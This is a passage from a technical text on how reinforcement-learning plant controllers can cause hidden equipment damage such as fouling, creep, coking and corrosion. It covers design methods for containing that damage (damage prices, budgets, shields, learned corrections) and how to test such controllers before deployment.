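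A boiler policy could also cause corrosion by reducing the air supply. Heating more air than the fuel needs wastes energy, so a policy rewarded for efficiency would tend to supply less. Zones with almost no oxygen can then form near the furnace walls, where sulphur compounds attack the tubes. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust may still give a normal reading, because it measures roughly the average for the whole furnace.

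Fouling depends on a balance between deposition and removal. For crude oil, engineers often use the Ebert–Panchal model:

dR/dt = a × Re^(−0.88) × exp( −E/(kT) ) − c × τ

R is the thermal resistance of the deposit, T is the temperature of the liquid next to the wall, and τ is the drag of the flow on the wall. Re, the Reynolds number, rises in proportion to flow speed; a and c are fitted constants, and E and k mean the same as in the Arrhenius relationship. The drag rises with roughly the 1.8th power of speed. Suppose deposition and removal are in balance in an exchanger, so that no deposit grows. Cutting the flow by 20% raises deposition by about 22% and reduces removal by 33%. Deposits then build up at a little over half the original deposition rate, even before allowing for the hotter wall that slower flow usually causes. A policy that cut the flow this much to save pump energy could therefore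 cause a clean exchanger to start fouling.

Creep is even more sensitive to temperature. The Larson–Miller relationship holds that, for a given stress, the quantity

T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

is constant, where T is the metal temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours and 20 is a typical constant for steels. A furnace tube that would last 100,000 hours at 550 °C lasts about 50,000 at 560 °C and 25,500 at 570 °C.

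Coking can raise the temperature of a tube's metal without changing the measured outlet temperature. Carbon on the inside of the tube insulates it, so the burners must heat the metal more to keep the fluid at the same temperature. If the layer makes the metal 20 °C hotter, the tube ages about four times as fast. More carbon also deposits on the hotter wall. A policy that holds the outlet at its setpoint will increase the firing to compensate, so its control of the outlet will look excellent while the tube ages faster.

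A policy can wear out a catalyst early while staying within the reactor's temperature limit. As a catalyst loses activity, operators raise the reactor temperature to keep production up, and they replace the catalyst when the temperature reaches its maximum. Suppose the starting temperature is 40 °C below the maximum. If the catalyst needs 1 °C more each month, it lasts 40 months. If the policy's choices raise this to 1.5 °C, it lasts about 27 months, and the plant has to shut down about a year earlier.

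### Integrity operating windows

The industry uses integrity operating windows to turn damage mechanisms into limits, an approach the American Petroleum Institute describes in its recommended practice API RP 584. Process engineers, corrosion specialists and inspectors go through a unit section by section. They list the ways each section can deteriorate, identify the process variables that drive each kind of damage, and agree on limits for those variables. They also agree on what operators should do when a variable leaves its window, and how quickly.

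The practice distinguishes limits by urgency. Crossing a critical limit could cause rapid damage, so operators must respond at once. A standard limit allows more time, because the damage matters only if the excursion lasts. Informational limits cover variables whose trends specialists follow, such as the iron content of a water sample, which can reveal corrosion upstream.

These windows are proxy constraints, but they are better than most of the limits in the earlier sections because people derived them from damage and wrote down the reasoning. Anyone building an RL controller for a process plant should start from them. One weakness is that an optimised policy can stay just inside a window's edge for years, as in the 40 °C example earlier, so the record of each window should state the damage rate at its edge.

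The other weakness is slow measurement. Many variables that matter for corrosion, such as chloride or dissolved iron, come from laboratory samples that may be taken only daily or weekly. A policy acting once a minute takes 10,080 actions between weekly samples. It cannot be held to a limit on a value it does not receive, so someone has to convert that limit into limits on flows and temperatures, with a margin for conversion error.

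The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia would be a good place to apply this approach. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP policies were running the plant's acid gas removal in closed loop. This process washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then uses steam heat to release the gases so that the solution can be reused. Aramco, which owns the plant, and Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

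"Amine use" could mean the amount of solution in circulation or the amount the plant has to replace. If it means circulation, and the plant removes the same quantity of acid gas, each litre of solution must absorb 11% to 18% more. Solution that carries more acid gas is generally more corrosive, and plants commonly limit the load for this reason. Less steam could also leave more acid gas in the solution after heating, which makes the hot end of the process more corrosive. But slower circulation causes less erosion in pipes and pumps. The net effect could be harmless or even beneficial, but an outsider cannot tell because the announcement does not mention corrosion or the acid gas load. Aramco's engineers could check by comparing the load from before and after the policies took over against the plant's existing operating window.

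### When the operating point moves, so should the inspection date

Inspectors set the date of the next inspection from the damage they expect, and they usually estimate it from past operation. For a vessel that is corroding evenly, the calculation is

remaining life = (measured thickness − minimum thickness) / corrosion rate

The American Petroleum Institute's inspection code for pressure vessels, API 510, generally limits the interval between internal inspections to half the remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter. If a wall is 10 mm thick, the minimum thickness is 8 mm and past readings show a loss of 0.125 mm a year, the remaining life is 16 years and the next inspection is due within eight.

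If a new controller takes over just after the inspection and doubles the corrosion rate, the wall reaches its minimum thickness in eight years, when the inspectors return. If it triples the rate, the wall reaches the minimum after five years and four months, and the vessel runs below its required thickness for more than two and a half years before anyone measures it. The halving rule therefore protects against at most a doubling of the rate, unless the ten-year cap has shortened the interval further. If the controller takes over halfway through the interval, the wall still has 1.5 mm to lose over the remaining four years, so it can withstand triple the old rate until the next inspection.

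Large plants often use risk-based inspection, described in the institute's API RP 580, instead of a fixed rule. For each item of equipment, engineers multiply the estimated probability of failure by the consequences, then inspect the highest-risk items most often and most thoroughly. The probability depends on the damage mechanisms, their expected rates, and how many good inspections the item has had. Engineers can therefore wait longer between inspections of a vessel with a long record of slow corrosion.

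That record becomes much less useful when a controller changes the operating point, and the damage may also move. If a policy cools the top of a column, for example, water may start to condense inside the column instead of in the pipe above it. Inspectors who return to their usual measuring points on the pipe would find less corrosion than before and could conclude that the new controller was causing less damage.

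Risk-based inspection plans are meant to change when process conditions do, but someone has to notice the change. Plants normally review a new controller as a formal modification. A retrained version that stays inside every existing operating window might not prompt another review, even if it runs the plant at a different temperature all year. The inspection team should therefore receive a regular summary of the main damage drivers, such as hours spent in each temperature range, and have an agreed rule for when a shift in them requires a new risk calculation.

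This arrangement will matter more as RL becomes easier to install. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the company's CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says that an FKDPP policy can now run as a block inside the plant controller, and that operators monitor it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The same release adds a function that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. The summary also says that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975.

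The ENEOS project took a year and a half and involved process engineers, operators and the supplier throughout. A plant that adds a policy as a standard block may use a much smaller team, possibly with no one responsible for inspection. The simplest safeguard is to require an inspector's signature before the block goes into closed loop, and to recalculate the next inspection date using the highest damage rate the policy's limits allow.

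## Designing the controller to account for damage

An engineer who expects a policy to do too much damage can redesign the controller instead of rejecting it. The table lists six approaches, roughly in order of how demanding they are. Designers often combine several.

| Approach | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | A margin on each limit | The limit is so strict that the policy saves little |
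| A price on damage in the reward | A damage law and a cost per unit of damage | The price is too low, so the policy pays it |
| A damage estimate as an input | An estimator that works the same way on the plant as in training | The policy has no reason to act on the estimate |
| A damage budget | A damage law accurate enough to add up over months | The policy spends the allowance too early, or the true total exceeds the estimate |
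| A shield that blocks actions | A model of everything the plant might do | The model omits a possible event, or the shield blocks every action |
| A learned correction | A conventional controller that can do the job alone, and a bound on the correction | The bound protects production but not the equipment |

### Tighter limits and prices

A hypothetical part illustrates how the approaches differ. As in the earlier 40 °C example, its damage rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, and an hour at 40 °C counts as one unit of damage. The part can take 100,000 units over its planned 20-year life, or 5,000 a year.

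Holding the part at 31.9 °C all year uses about 5,000 units. A limit of 31.9 °C would therefore keep the damage within the allowance whatever the policy did. But it would also prevent a plant from saving money by running at 40 °C on a few hot days, even though those days would use up little of the part's life.

The margin can also vary with uncertainty. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, simulate a controller that must infer the system's true state from its readings. They prove that the real system stays within a limit if the prediction stays within it by at least L × σ and the prediction error is no more than σ. σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and L is the most the quantity being limited can change per unit of error. For a single normally distributed quantity, the error exceeds σ in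 the harmful direction 16% of the time. A margin of 2.33 × L × σ would reduce the chance of an error too large for the margin to 1%.

Their controller sets the margin in proportion to "surprise", which measures how improbable the latest reading was under the model. The margin therefore grows when the plant changes suddenly. Slow corrosion that does not affect the readings causes no surprise, so it would not increase the margin.

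A price on damage lets the policy accept wear when the saving is worth it. The reward becomes

r(t) = −(energy cost) − p × d(t)

where p is the price of one unit of damage. If replacing the imaginary part costs €200,000, including lost production, each of its 100,000 units is worth €2.

Suppose the plant can run at either 30 °C or 40 °C. Running at 40 °C saves €3 an hour in the 1,000 hottest hours of the year, €0.80 an hour in 3,000 mild hours, and nothing the rest of the time. It also causes an extra half unit of damage an hour, which costs €1 an hour. Under the policy, the plant therefore runs at 40 °C only in the hottest hours and accumulates 4,880 units of damage a year, just within the allowance.

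If the engineer leaves out lost production and sets the price at €1.50, the extra damage costs only €0.75 an hour, so running hot pays in the mild hours too. The policy then runs at 40 °C for 4,000 hours a year and does 6,380 units of damage, which wears the part out in less than 16 years. Lowering the price by 25% has raised the damage by 31%. An engineer can look for such jumps before training by plotting yearly damage against the price.

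### Giving the policy a damage estimate

A policy that receives an estimate of the damage so far can treat a worn machine differently from a new one, but the estimate alone is not enough. If the reward depends only on energy use, and a worn machine uses no more energy than a new one, the best action is the same at every level of damage.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated agents that received an estimate of their possible states with agents that had a shield to block unsafe actions. Agents with only the estimate still made unsafe choices during training. The estimate summarised the past, but avoiding harm also requires predicting where an action could lead.

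A safety constraint also falls short if the policy is not given the history. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained policies under constraints that depended on past behaviour. A policy that received only the current state could not fully comply, so they also gave their main policy a summary of the history.

Designers should train the policy with the same estimator, noise and filter that it will have in the plant, since filtering alone greatly extended the life of the simulated batteries. They should also start training runs at different levels of damage. If every run starts with new equipment and lasts a week, the policy never learns how to run a worn machine.

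Extra inputs make training harder. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grid-balancing signal between two batteries and measures their wear by rainflow counting. One of its methods stores a separate value for every combination of state and action, which is practical only for small problems. Larger problems require approximating these values.

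### How a damage budget works

Over T steps, a damage budget sets the limit

d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T−1) ≤ K(0)

where K(0) is the allowance at the start. If K(t) is the amount left at step t, then

K(t+1) = K(t) − d(t)

The controller stays within the allowance as long as K does not fall below zero.

Without K, the controller would need its whole history to determine whether another hour at 40 °C was acceptable. With two temperatures to choose from each hour, a day has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible histories. But the day's damage depends only on how many hours the part spent at 40 °C, so K can take just 25 values. Adding K to the state turns a limit on the whole history into a limit on the current state, which ordinary RL methods can handle.

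Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove that each policy that uses the full history has an equivalent in the enlarged problem, with the same expected reward and the same compliance. They also prove that a policy in the enlarged problem that uses only the current state and K can do as well as any other. The proof assumes that each step does either zero or one unit of damage, that the controller observes this damage, and that the process eventually ends.

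In one example, an agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If the damage budget is five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A memoryless policy cannot track how much damage it has done, so the only one certain to stay within the budget always goes right, which earns the least. If the limit applies only to average damage, a memoryless policy can go left with probability 5/6 at each step. It does five units of damage on average but exceeds five in about a third of runs.

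The remaining budget must also cover damage that the plant cannot avoid later. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget of an action as the smallest K with which the controller can take that action and still be certain to comply:

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum covers the worst possible outcome s′, and the minimum corresponds to the controller making the gentlest choices afterwards. The controller may take an action only if K is at least k*.

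Calculating k* requires knowing which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The learner still has to see each rare outcome at least once. In a plant model with 1,000 states and 10 actions, where the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the learner needs about 21,000 samples of every action in every state to be 99% sure of finding every possible outcome, according to the paper's bound. Collecting that many samples is feasible in a simulator but not on a working plant.

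### A yearly allowance

Running the hypothetical part at 30 °C all year uses 4,380 of its 5,000 units. The remaining 620 units are enough to run it at 40 °C instead for 1,240 hours. If h hours remain after the current one, running at 40 °C this hour requires a budget of at least 1 + 0.5 × h units.

On 1 October, 2,208 hours remain in the year, and running the plant at 30 °C for all of them uses 1,104 units. If K is 1,150, the plant can still run at 40 °C for 92 of those hours. If K has fallen to 1,104, the plant has to stay at 30 °C until the new year.

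The most profitable plan uses 40 °C in all 1,000 of the hottest hours and in 240 mild ones, which saves €3,192. A policy with an effective horizon of 25 hours, like the heat-pump policies, would not keep the allowance for summer. It could use all 1,240 hours in mild spring weather and save only €992. The budget would still protect the part, but the plant would lose most of the savings. A simple remedy is to release the allowance month by month, with more in summer.

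*Sauté RL* (2022) extends the method to steps that can each cause any amount of damage. The allowance is the starting value of K, so one trained policy can work with different allowances. An operator could change K after an inspection without retraining, as long as the new value was within the range used in training.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses past records to learn which states are safe for each remaining damage budget. The method can also track a separate budget for each kind of damage, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five budgets with 100 levels each have 10 billion combinations.

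The simplest version of the method divides the remaining budget by γ at every step. This is correct for a limit on discounted costs but wrong for damage in metal, which does not shrink over time. With γ at 0.99, an unused budget would double in 69 steps, as if the damage had been repaired. Setting γ to 1 for the damage avoids this.

### When the damage is only an estimate

On a real plant, d comes from a damage law, so K is also an estimate. Random errors in individual hours matter little because they mostly cancel. If each hourly estimate has an independent error of 30%, the yearly total is off by about 0.3%.

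An error in the damage law itself does not cancel out. If the true damage could be 10% higher than the estimate, the controller has to keep the estimated total below 4,545 units (5,000/1.1) to keep the true total below 5,000.

| How far true damage could exceed the estimate | Usable allowance (units) | Hours available at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 1,240 |
| 5% | 4,762 | 763 |
| 10% | 4,545 | 330 |
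| 20% | 4,167 | None; even at 30 °C, the allowance runs out 18 days early |

An error of about 14% leaves no hours at 40 °C, and many damage laws have larger errors than that. The policy's input should be the best estimate of K minus the possible error, because the best estimate alone would leave no reserve.

An inspection can restore much of the lost allowance. Suppose the plant runs at 30 °C for half the year, and inspectors then measure the wear as 2,190 units, to within 2%. If the damage law is off by the same percentage at both temperatures, the policy can run the plant at 40 °C for about 1,040 hours in the second half. But data from 30 °C alone can't show whether that assumption is true, so a cautious engineer would allow only some of those hours before the next inspection.

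### Price or budget?

Putting a price on damage and setting a damage budget lead to different decisions when conditions change. Suppose an unusually hot year has 2,000 hours in which running at 40 °C saves €3 an hour. With a price of €2 per unit of damage, the policy runs at 40 °C for all 2,000 hours and does 5,380 units of damage. With the budget, it stops after 1,240 hours. The plant gives up the other 760 hours, each worth €2 after subtracting the cost of wear, for a total of €1,520.

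If the allowance is just one year's share of a 20-year life, the price leads to the better decision, because a cool year can make up for a hot one. But if a vessel wall can lose only 5,000 units before its next inspection, the engineer needs the budget, because saving €1,520 does not justify running the vessel below its required thickness.

A damage budget also depends more heavily than a damage penalty on how damage is measured. If the damage law underestimates wear, the records will show that the equipment stayed within budget when the true total exceeded it. An operator who uses a penalty expects the total to vary and so has a reason to check it.

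Many RL methods for constrained problems turn a budget into a penalty and adjust its weight during training, as Le and colleagues did for their humidity limit, so the reward keeps changing. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this by putting the accumulated excess into the state. Applied to damage, their variable z is the damage so far minus the amount allowed by a permitted average rate. An extra unit of damage adds no penalty while z is below zero. Above zero, the penalty per extra unit rises steadily until z reaches a chosen level, then stays constant. The total penalty for a run depends only on the final value of z.

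They prove that, with high probability, the excess grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. Running four times as long therefore about doubles the bound on the excess, and the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. This controls the long-run rate of damage but does not guarantee the total for any particular year. The proof also assumes that the controller observes the plant's full state.

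Yu and colleagues note that a limit on discounted cost may not limit the long-run average. A controller could do no damage for 1,000 steps and then one unit at every step forever. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, its discounted total would be only 0.004, compared with 100 if the damage had started at the first step.

### When the true state is hidden

Most of these guarantees assume that the controller can observe or calculate the damage. Zaccaria and colleagues study the harder case, in which the policy receives only a window of recent readings and actions. A policy that meets the limit in this simplified model may exceed it on the real plant, because the window omits earlier readings and actions. The engineer can compensate by lowering the limit by the largest possible error, calculated from the bound in the first section.

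With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost is at most 100. If each new action and reading removes at least a tenth of any disagreement about the plant's state, the window needs 94 past steps to reduce the error to 1. The paper's method stores a separate entry for every possible window. Its test problem has five possible observations and four possible actions, so windows of three past steps need about 40,000 entries, and windows of 94 would need about 10¹²³.

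The guarantee also covers only the average over all the policies that training produces. Half of them could exceed the limit if the other half stayed far enough below it, so the final policy needs its own test.

Low and Kumar start with simulated runs labelled safe or unsafe, so they need no damage formula. A neural network processes each run step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened, and estimates the probability that each step is safe. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole run is safe, and training compares this result with the run's label. The network can therefore learn which parts of a run made it unsafe. They then train the policy to keep the share of safe runs above a chosen level, automatically adjusting how heavily safety counts against reward.

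This method could suit a plant whose inspectors can recognise damage but whose engineers have no damage law. Getting enough labels would be difficult. Inspecting 20 pumps once a year for five years gives only 100 labels, each covering about 105,000 five-minute steps. Most of the pumps would probably be undamaged, so the network would have few examples of damage. Low and Kumar could label as many simulated runs as they needed, using a rule hidden from the network.

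A shield can give a stronger guarantee by tracking every state the plant might be in. The shield built by Carr and colleagues updates this set of states after each action and reading. It allows an action only if the plant will still be able to avoid the forbidden states, whichever state in the set it is actually in. The shield does not need probabilities, but its model has to include every transition that can happen. If the model leaves out a form of corrosion, the shield gives no protection against it.

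When no sensor measures the wear, the shield has to limit the highest total damage the part could have accumulated. If the damage law for the hypothetical part could be 20% too low, that total rises by 0.6 units an hour at 30 °C, and the shield would have to stop the part after 8,333 hours, as in the last row of the table. The designer therefore has to give the plant a safe state that it can always reach, such as a shutdown for inspection.

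The researchers also found that agents trained with a shield could stay safe after it was gradually removed. They suggest removing the shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. With hidden damage, nobody would notice a violation until the next inspection, so the shield should stay in place.

Shields of this type can take a great deal of computation. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) explain that the number of sets to track grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states, there are more than a million possible sets. Their method divides the problem into smaller parts, each with its own shield, and handles problems about 100 times as large as earlier methods could.

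Wear can be simpler to track because it only increases. If the possible damage levels always form a continuous range, the software needs to store only the lowest and highest possible levels. With 20 damage levels, there are 210 possible ranges.

### Adding a learned correction

A designer can also keep the conventional controller and let a policy make only small adjustments. In Kwon and colleagues' pumped-storage study, the conventional guide-vane controller keeps the main job of delivering the promised average power over each five-minute block. The damage-aware RL policy changes only the pump's speed, by up to 4 Hz above or below the rated 50 Hz. A filter smooths the changes by moving the correction 35% of the way to its new value each second.

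The reward penalises damage and gives a bonus for efficiency. It does not penalise errors of less than 0.5 MW in the block's average power, so the policy gets no extra reward for wearing the machine to achieve accuracy that the grid does not need.

In this model, the most efficient speed falls from 53 Hz at a demand of 30 MW to 47 Hz at 70 MW. The table shows the average difference from that speed and the average error in delivered power, first in normal conditions and then under sharp changes in demand.

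| Controller | Speed difference (Hz) | Power error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed | 1.27 / 1.24 | 0.19 / 1.16 |
| Fixed controller with learned correction | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 1.18 |
| MPC with variable speed | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 1.30 |

The division of work seems effective: the speed is nearly ideal, and the power error rises only slightly. But the pump may not have needed RL for this. The simulator calculates the best speed from a simple formula:

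best speed = 50 − 0.15 × (demand − 50)

with speed in Hz and demand in MW. A controller could use this formula directly. In the normal test, the rotor's delay would leave an average difference of about 0.04 Hz, similar to the RL policy's result. The paper does not test this option. RL would have more to offer on a real pump whose best speed changed with wear or water level in ways that nobody had mapped.

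The 4 Hz limit on the policy's correction does not limit the damage. At 30 MW, the best speed is 53 Hz, but a faulty policy could choose 46 Hz. It would then be 7 Hz from the best speed, while the fixed-speed controller, at 50 Hz, would be 3 Hz away. In the paper's model, the efficiency loss grows with the square of this difference, so the faulty policy's loss would be 5.4 times the fixed-speed controller's. A better rule would let the policy move the speed only from 50 Hz towards the estimated best value. For any learned correction, an engineer should calculate the damage from holding the worst permitted correction for the equipment's whole planned life.

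### Why one machine cannot safely learn its own wear rate

It is tempting to let the controller learn the damage law while it runs, but in Maass's wear model, a machine has to wear to reveal its resistance κ. Suppose two units do the same work but have different resistances, κ₁ and κ₂. Each step lowers a unit's remaining integrity M by d/κ, so adding up the steps gives the difference between them:

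M₁ − M₂ ≈ (1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁) × Σ d

At the start, the sum is zero and the units look identical. They can differ only after they have worn. If σ is the error in a reading of M, telling them apart requires roughly

Σ d ≥ (z_α + z_β) × σ / |1/κ₁ − 1/κ₂|

where z_α and z_β depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections.

For example, suppose M is 1 for a new unit, κ is 1 for a normal unit and 0.8 for a weak one, and σ is 0.02. With 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections, a single reading can distinguish the two units only after Σ d reaches 0.23. By then the normal unit has lost 23% of its integrity and the weak one 29%. If the measurement is ten times as accurate, the losses are only 2.3% and 2.9%, so the argument is strongest when the readings are poor.

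The result assumes that κ stays constant, that it affects wear only by dividing d, and that the controller learns about the unit only through a noisy signal of its condition. In Maass's simulations, that signal also varies in strength between units, so a strong signal could mean a worn unit or a sensitive sensor. All the observations together explained at most 4% of the variation in κ. When the analysis could use the true condition of the tissue, it explained 87% to 97%.

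Rare sudden failures are even harder to learn from. Suppose a machine's yearly chance of failure is either 1% or 3%. Any test that tries to tell which, using only 20 years of data from that machine, will have false alarm and missed detection rates that add up to at least 60%.

Pooling data from a fleet of machines can solve this problem. With 200 similar machines over five years, an operator would expect about 10 failures at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. But fleet data only shows how much machines vary, so the operator still can't tell from it where a particular machine falls within that range. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) models this variation much as Clark and colleagues do, but uses complete run-to-failure histories, which are scarce where operators replace parts early.

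An inspection can then narrow the range for one machine. Suppose fleet records show that wear rates vary with a standard deviation of 20%. Once a machine has used about a tenth of its life, inspectors measure its wear with an error of 1% of its total life. This measurement gives the machine's wear rate with an error of about 10%, and combining it with the fleet data reduces the error to 9%. An engineer allowing for two standard deviations must assume wear 40% faster than expected before the inspection, but only 18% faster afterwards. If the measurement error were 5% of total life, the inspection would barely help.

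Sensor readings can also help between inspections if they respond to the damage. *Risk or Replace* (2026) gives the example of estimating a turbine blade's wear from vibration, pressure and temperature. Its model assumes that the wear in each interval follows the same distribution, but this assumption fails if a policy runs the machine hotter in summer. An engineer can partly correct for this by comparing the wear with the damage law's prediction for the actual temperatures, instead of with the hours run.

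It is therefore reasonable to start a new machine on a budget that suits one of the fleet's weaker machines, then relax it after an early inspection. Maass's simulation of floor layers suggests that such caution can lengthen working life but reduce total output. Floor layers who protected their knees from the first day worked until age 61.5 on average, compared with 59.6 for those who changed their work in response to remembered pain, but their total career output was about 5% lower.

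## Testing a controller before it takes over

A policy needs testing before it runs the plant, no matter how its designer accounts for damage. The table gives one sensible order for the tests, in six stages. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment and moving to realistic hardware before production. The table combines this advice with the replay and advisory stages that ENEOS used at Yokkaichi and the gradual widening of the operating range that Google planned.

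| Stage | What passing shows about immediate safety | What passing shows about hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The policy keeps its limits in the modelled conditions | Nothing, unless the test includes a damage model |
| Replay of old records | It chooses sensible actions in situations that have occurred | How its actions differ from the old ones, but not where they lead |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing, communications and fallback work | How often valves and motors would really move |
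| Advisory mode | Operators find its actions reasonable on live data | Little, because operators filter out some actions |
| Closed loop, narrow authority | The plant stays within limits without approval of each action | Whether starts, hours and temperatures stay in a familiar range |
| Closed loop, wider authority | The same over a wider range | How much time the plant spends at new operating points, whose effects only inspection can confirm |

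### Simulators that cannot fail a damaging policy

A test can fail a policy only for something the test measures. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chiller-plant simulator built at DeepMind. It gives the policy 14 kinds of observation, including temperatures, flow rates and power. The reward depends only on the plant's power W:

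r = 1 / (W/α + 1)

where α is a scaling constant. Limits on water temperature and the number of chillers can end a run early. Two policies that use the same power and keep the same limits therefore get the same score, even if one starts a chiller ten times as often.

Each test run also lasted only 50 simulated minutes, divided into ten five-minute steps. That is too short to test a rule like the one in the real chiller trials, which prohibited switching a machine on and off more than once every two hours. The simulator needs about ten seconds of computing per step, so simulating a full year would take about 12 days. A tester could instead simulate a few representative weeks from each season.

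An engineer can often calculate the damage after the simulation has run, by applying a damage law to the temperatures and starts it produced. This works for damage that does not change how the plant behaves, such as wear in a bearing. Fouling has to be part of the simulation, because a fouled heat exchanger transfers less heat and the policy will react to that.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends checking how well a simulated test reveals faults before relying on it. For hidden damage, the simplest check is to run the test on a policy known to be harmful, such as one that switches the compressor at alternate steps or holds the highest permitted temperature all year. If that policy passes, the test cannot detect that kind of damage, so a pass for the real policy is no evidence that it avoids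 it.

### Worn equipment, biased sensors and unfavourable parameters

Even a simulator that models damage can give false reassurance if the test uses the same damage law as training, because the policy has already learned to do well under that law. The tester should therefore vary the damage law, the equipment and the sensors in combination.

The hypothetical part from the previous section has an allowance of 5,000 units of damage a year. The policy uses exactly that amount by spending 1,240 hours at 40 °C and the rest of the year at 30 °C. If the plant could tolerate 6,250 units a year, damage at that rate would shorten the part's life from 20 years to 16.

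| Test condition | Damage in a year (units) | Within 6,250? |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 5,000 | Yes |
| Temperature sensor reads 1 °C low | 5,359 | Yes |
| True damage is 10% above the estimate | 5,500 | Yes |
| The part is worn and wears 20% faster | 6,000 | Yes |
| All three together | 7,074 | No |

Testing each problem separately would have missed the failure.

Sensor bias needs its own test because random noise of similar size causes much less damage. If noise makes the true temperature vary around its target with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the yearly damage rises by about 0.2%, compared with 7% for a constant error of 1 °C. The software that Chervonyi and colleagues built around their simulator can add both noise and slow sensor drift.

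The worse extreme of a parameter isn't always obvious. Suppose the damage rate doubles every 8 °C instead of the assumed 10 °C. If engineers measured the rate at 30 °C, the true yearly total is 5,234 units, more than they expected, but if they measured it at 40 °C, the total is only 4,402. The tester has to run both extremes and know the temperature at which the rate was measured.

A tester can represent aged equipment by refitting the simulator to data from an old machine. The chiller model of Chervonyi and colleagues has four constants fitted to measurements. An engineer could fit them separately to data from just before and just after a cleaning, which would give constants for a fouled chiller and a clean one. The paper describes its checks of the simulator's accuracy as "not exhaustive", so a tester should also compare the simulator's predictions with plant data from outside the period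 used for fitting.

### The Industrial Benchmark

Researchers often use the Industrial Benchmark, an open-source simulator, as a standard test with hidden wear. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues designed it to be as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine, without copying any real machine (*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, 2017). The policy adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, while an outside demand p changes how the system responds.

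A complete description of the system takes 20 numbers, and the policy receives six of them. The hidden ones include two that affect fatigue. Each can start growing by 10% a step, and fatigue then jumps to a higher level. The benchmark is realistic in that the latest readings do not show how close the system is to this jump.

However, fatigue itself is among the six visible numbers, and it enters the reward directly:

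reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

Hein and colleagues explain that the real tasks behind the benchmark always had a known reward, so they made everything that affects the reward observable. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the hardest part of hidden damage, because the policy receives information at every step about how much fatigue its actions cause. In a real plant, that information might come from one inspection a year.

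The benchmark's fatigue is also partly reversible. Its two hidden variables return to low values as soon as the settings enter certain ranges, whereas a crack in metal would remain. The fatigue is closer to a rate of wear than to accumulated wear.

The benchmark was still in use in 2026. Gu changed the reward to make reaching a target velocity the main aim, with small penalties for consumption and fatigue as tie-breakers. A fatigue reading of 50 carried the same penalty as missing the target by 5 points on a scale of 100. The best policies lowered the gain to its minimum, which Gu calls an "eco-mode" that minimises all the penalties.

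The original formulas suggest something different. For gain g and velocity v, before random effects and the hidden variables, they are

operating cost = exp[ (2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100 ]

basic fatigue = 30,000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01 × g²

With p and v both at 70, lowering the gain from its usual starting value of 50 to zero cuts the operating cost by 71% but raises basic fatigue by 60%. If Gu's version kept these formulas, the policy saved energy but increased wear, even though it could observe the wear. Lowering the gain also improves the original reward, so the lower weight on fatigue is not the only reason for this behavior.

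A researcher could make the benchmark a test of hidden damage by removing fatigue from the observations and training the policy with an imperfect estimate of it. The score would use the equipment's true total fatigue, which would be hidden from the policy and never reset. This would show whether a method still protects equipment when it relies on an incorrect damage law.

### Replay and old records

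In a replay test, engineers feed the policy past readings and compare its actions with those of the old controller or operators. Replay is good for finding absurd actions and testing the policy on past faults. However, the recorded readings result from the old actions, so the policy's mistakes do not build up as they could in operation.

Suppose a policy raises the temperature setpoint by half a degree whenever the reading is below 39.5 °C, and the old plant always ran at 30 °C. In replay, the policy recommends 30.5 °C every time, which looks harmless. In closed loop, the setpoint would reach 39.5 °C in about an hour and a half if the policy acted every five minutes.

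Off-policy evaluation tries to do better by estimating from old records what a new policy would have achieved. One common method, importance sampling, gives each recorded run a weight:

w = product over all steps of [ π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ]

A controller chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). Runs count for more if the new controller would have been likely to produce them, and the weighted average of the runs' results estimates how the new controller would perform.

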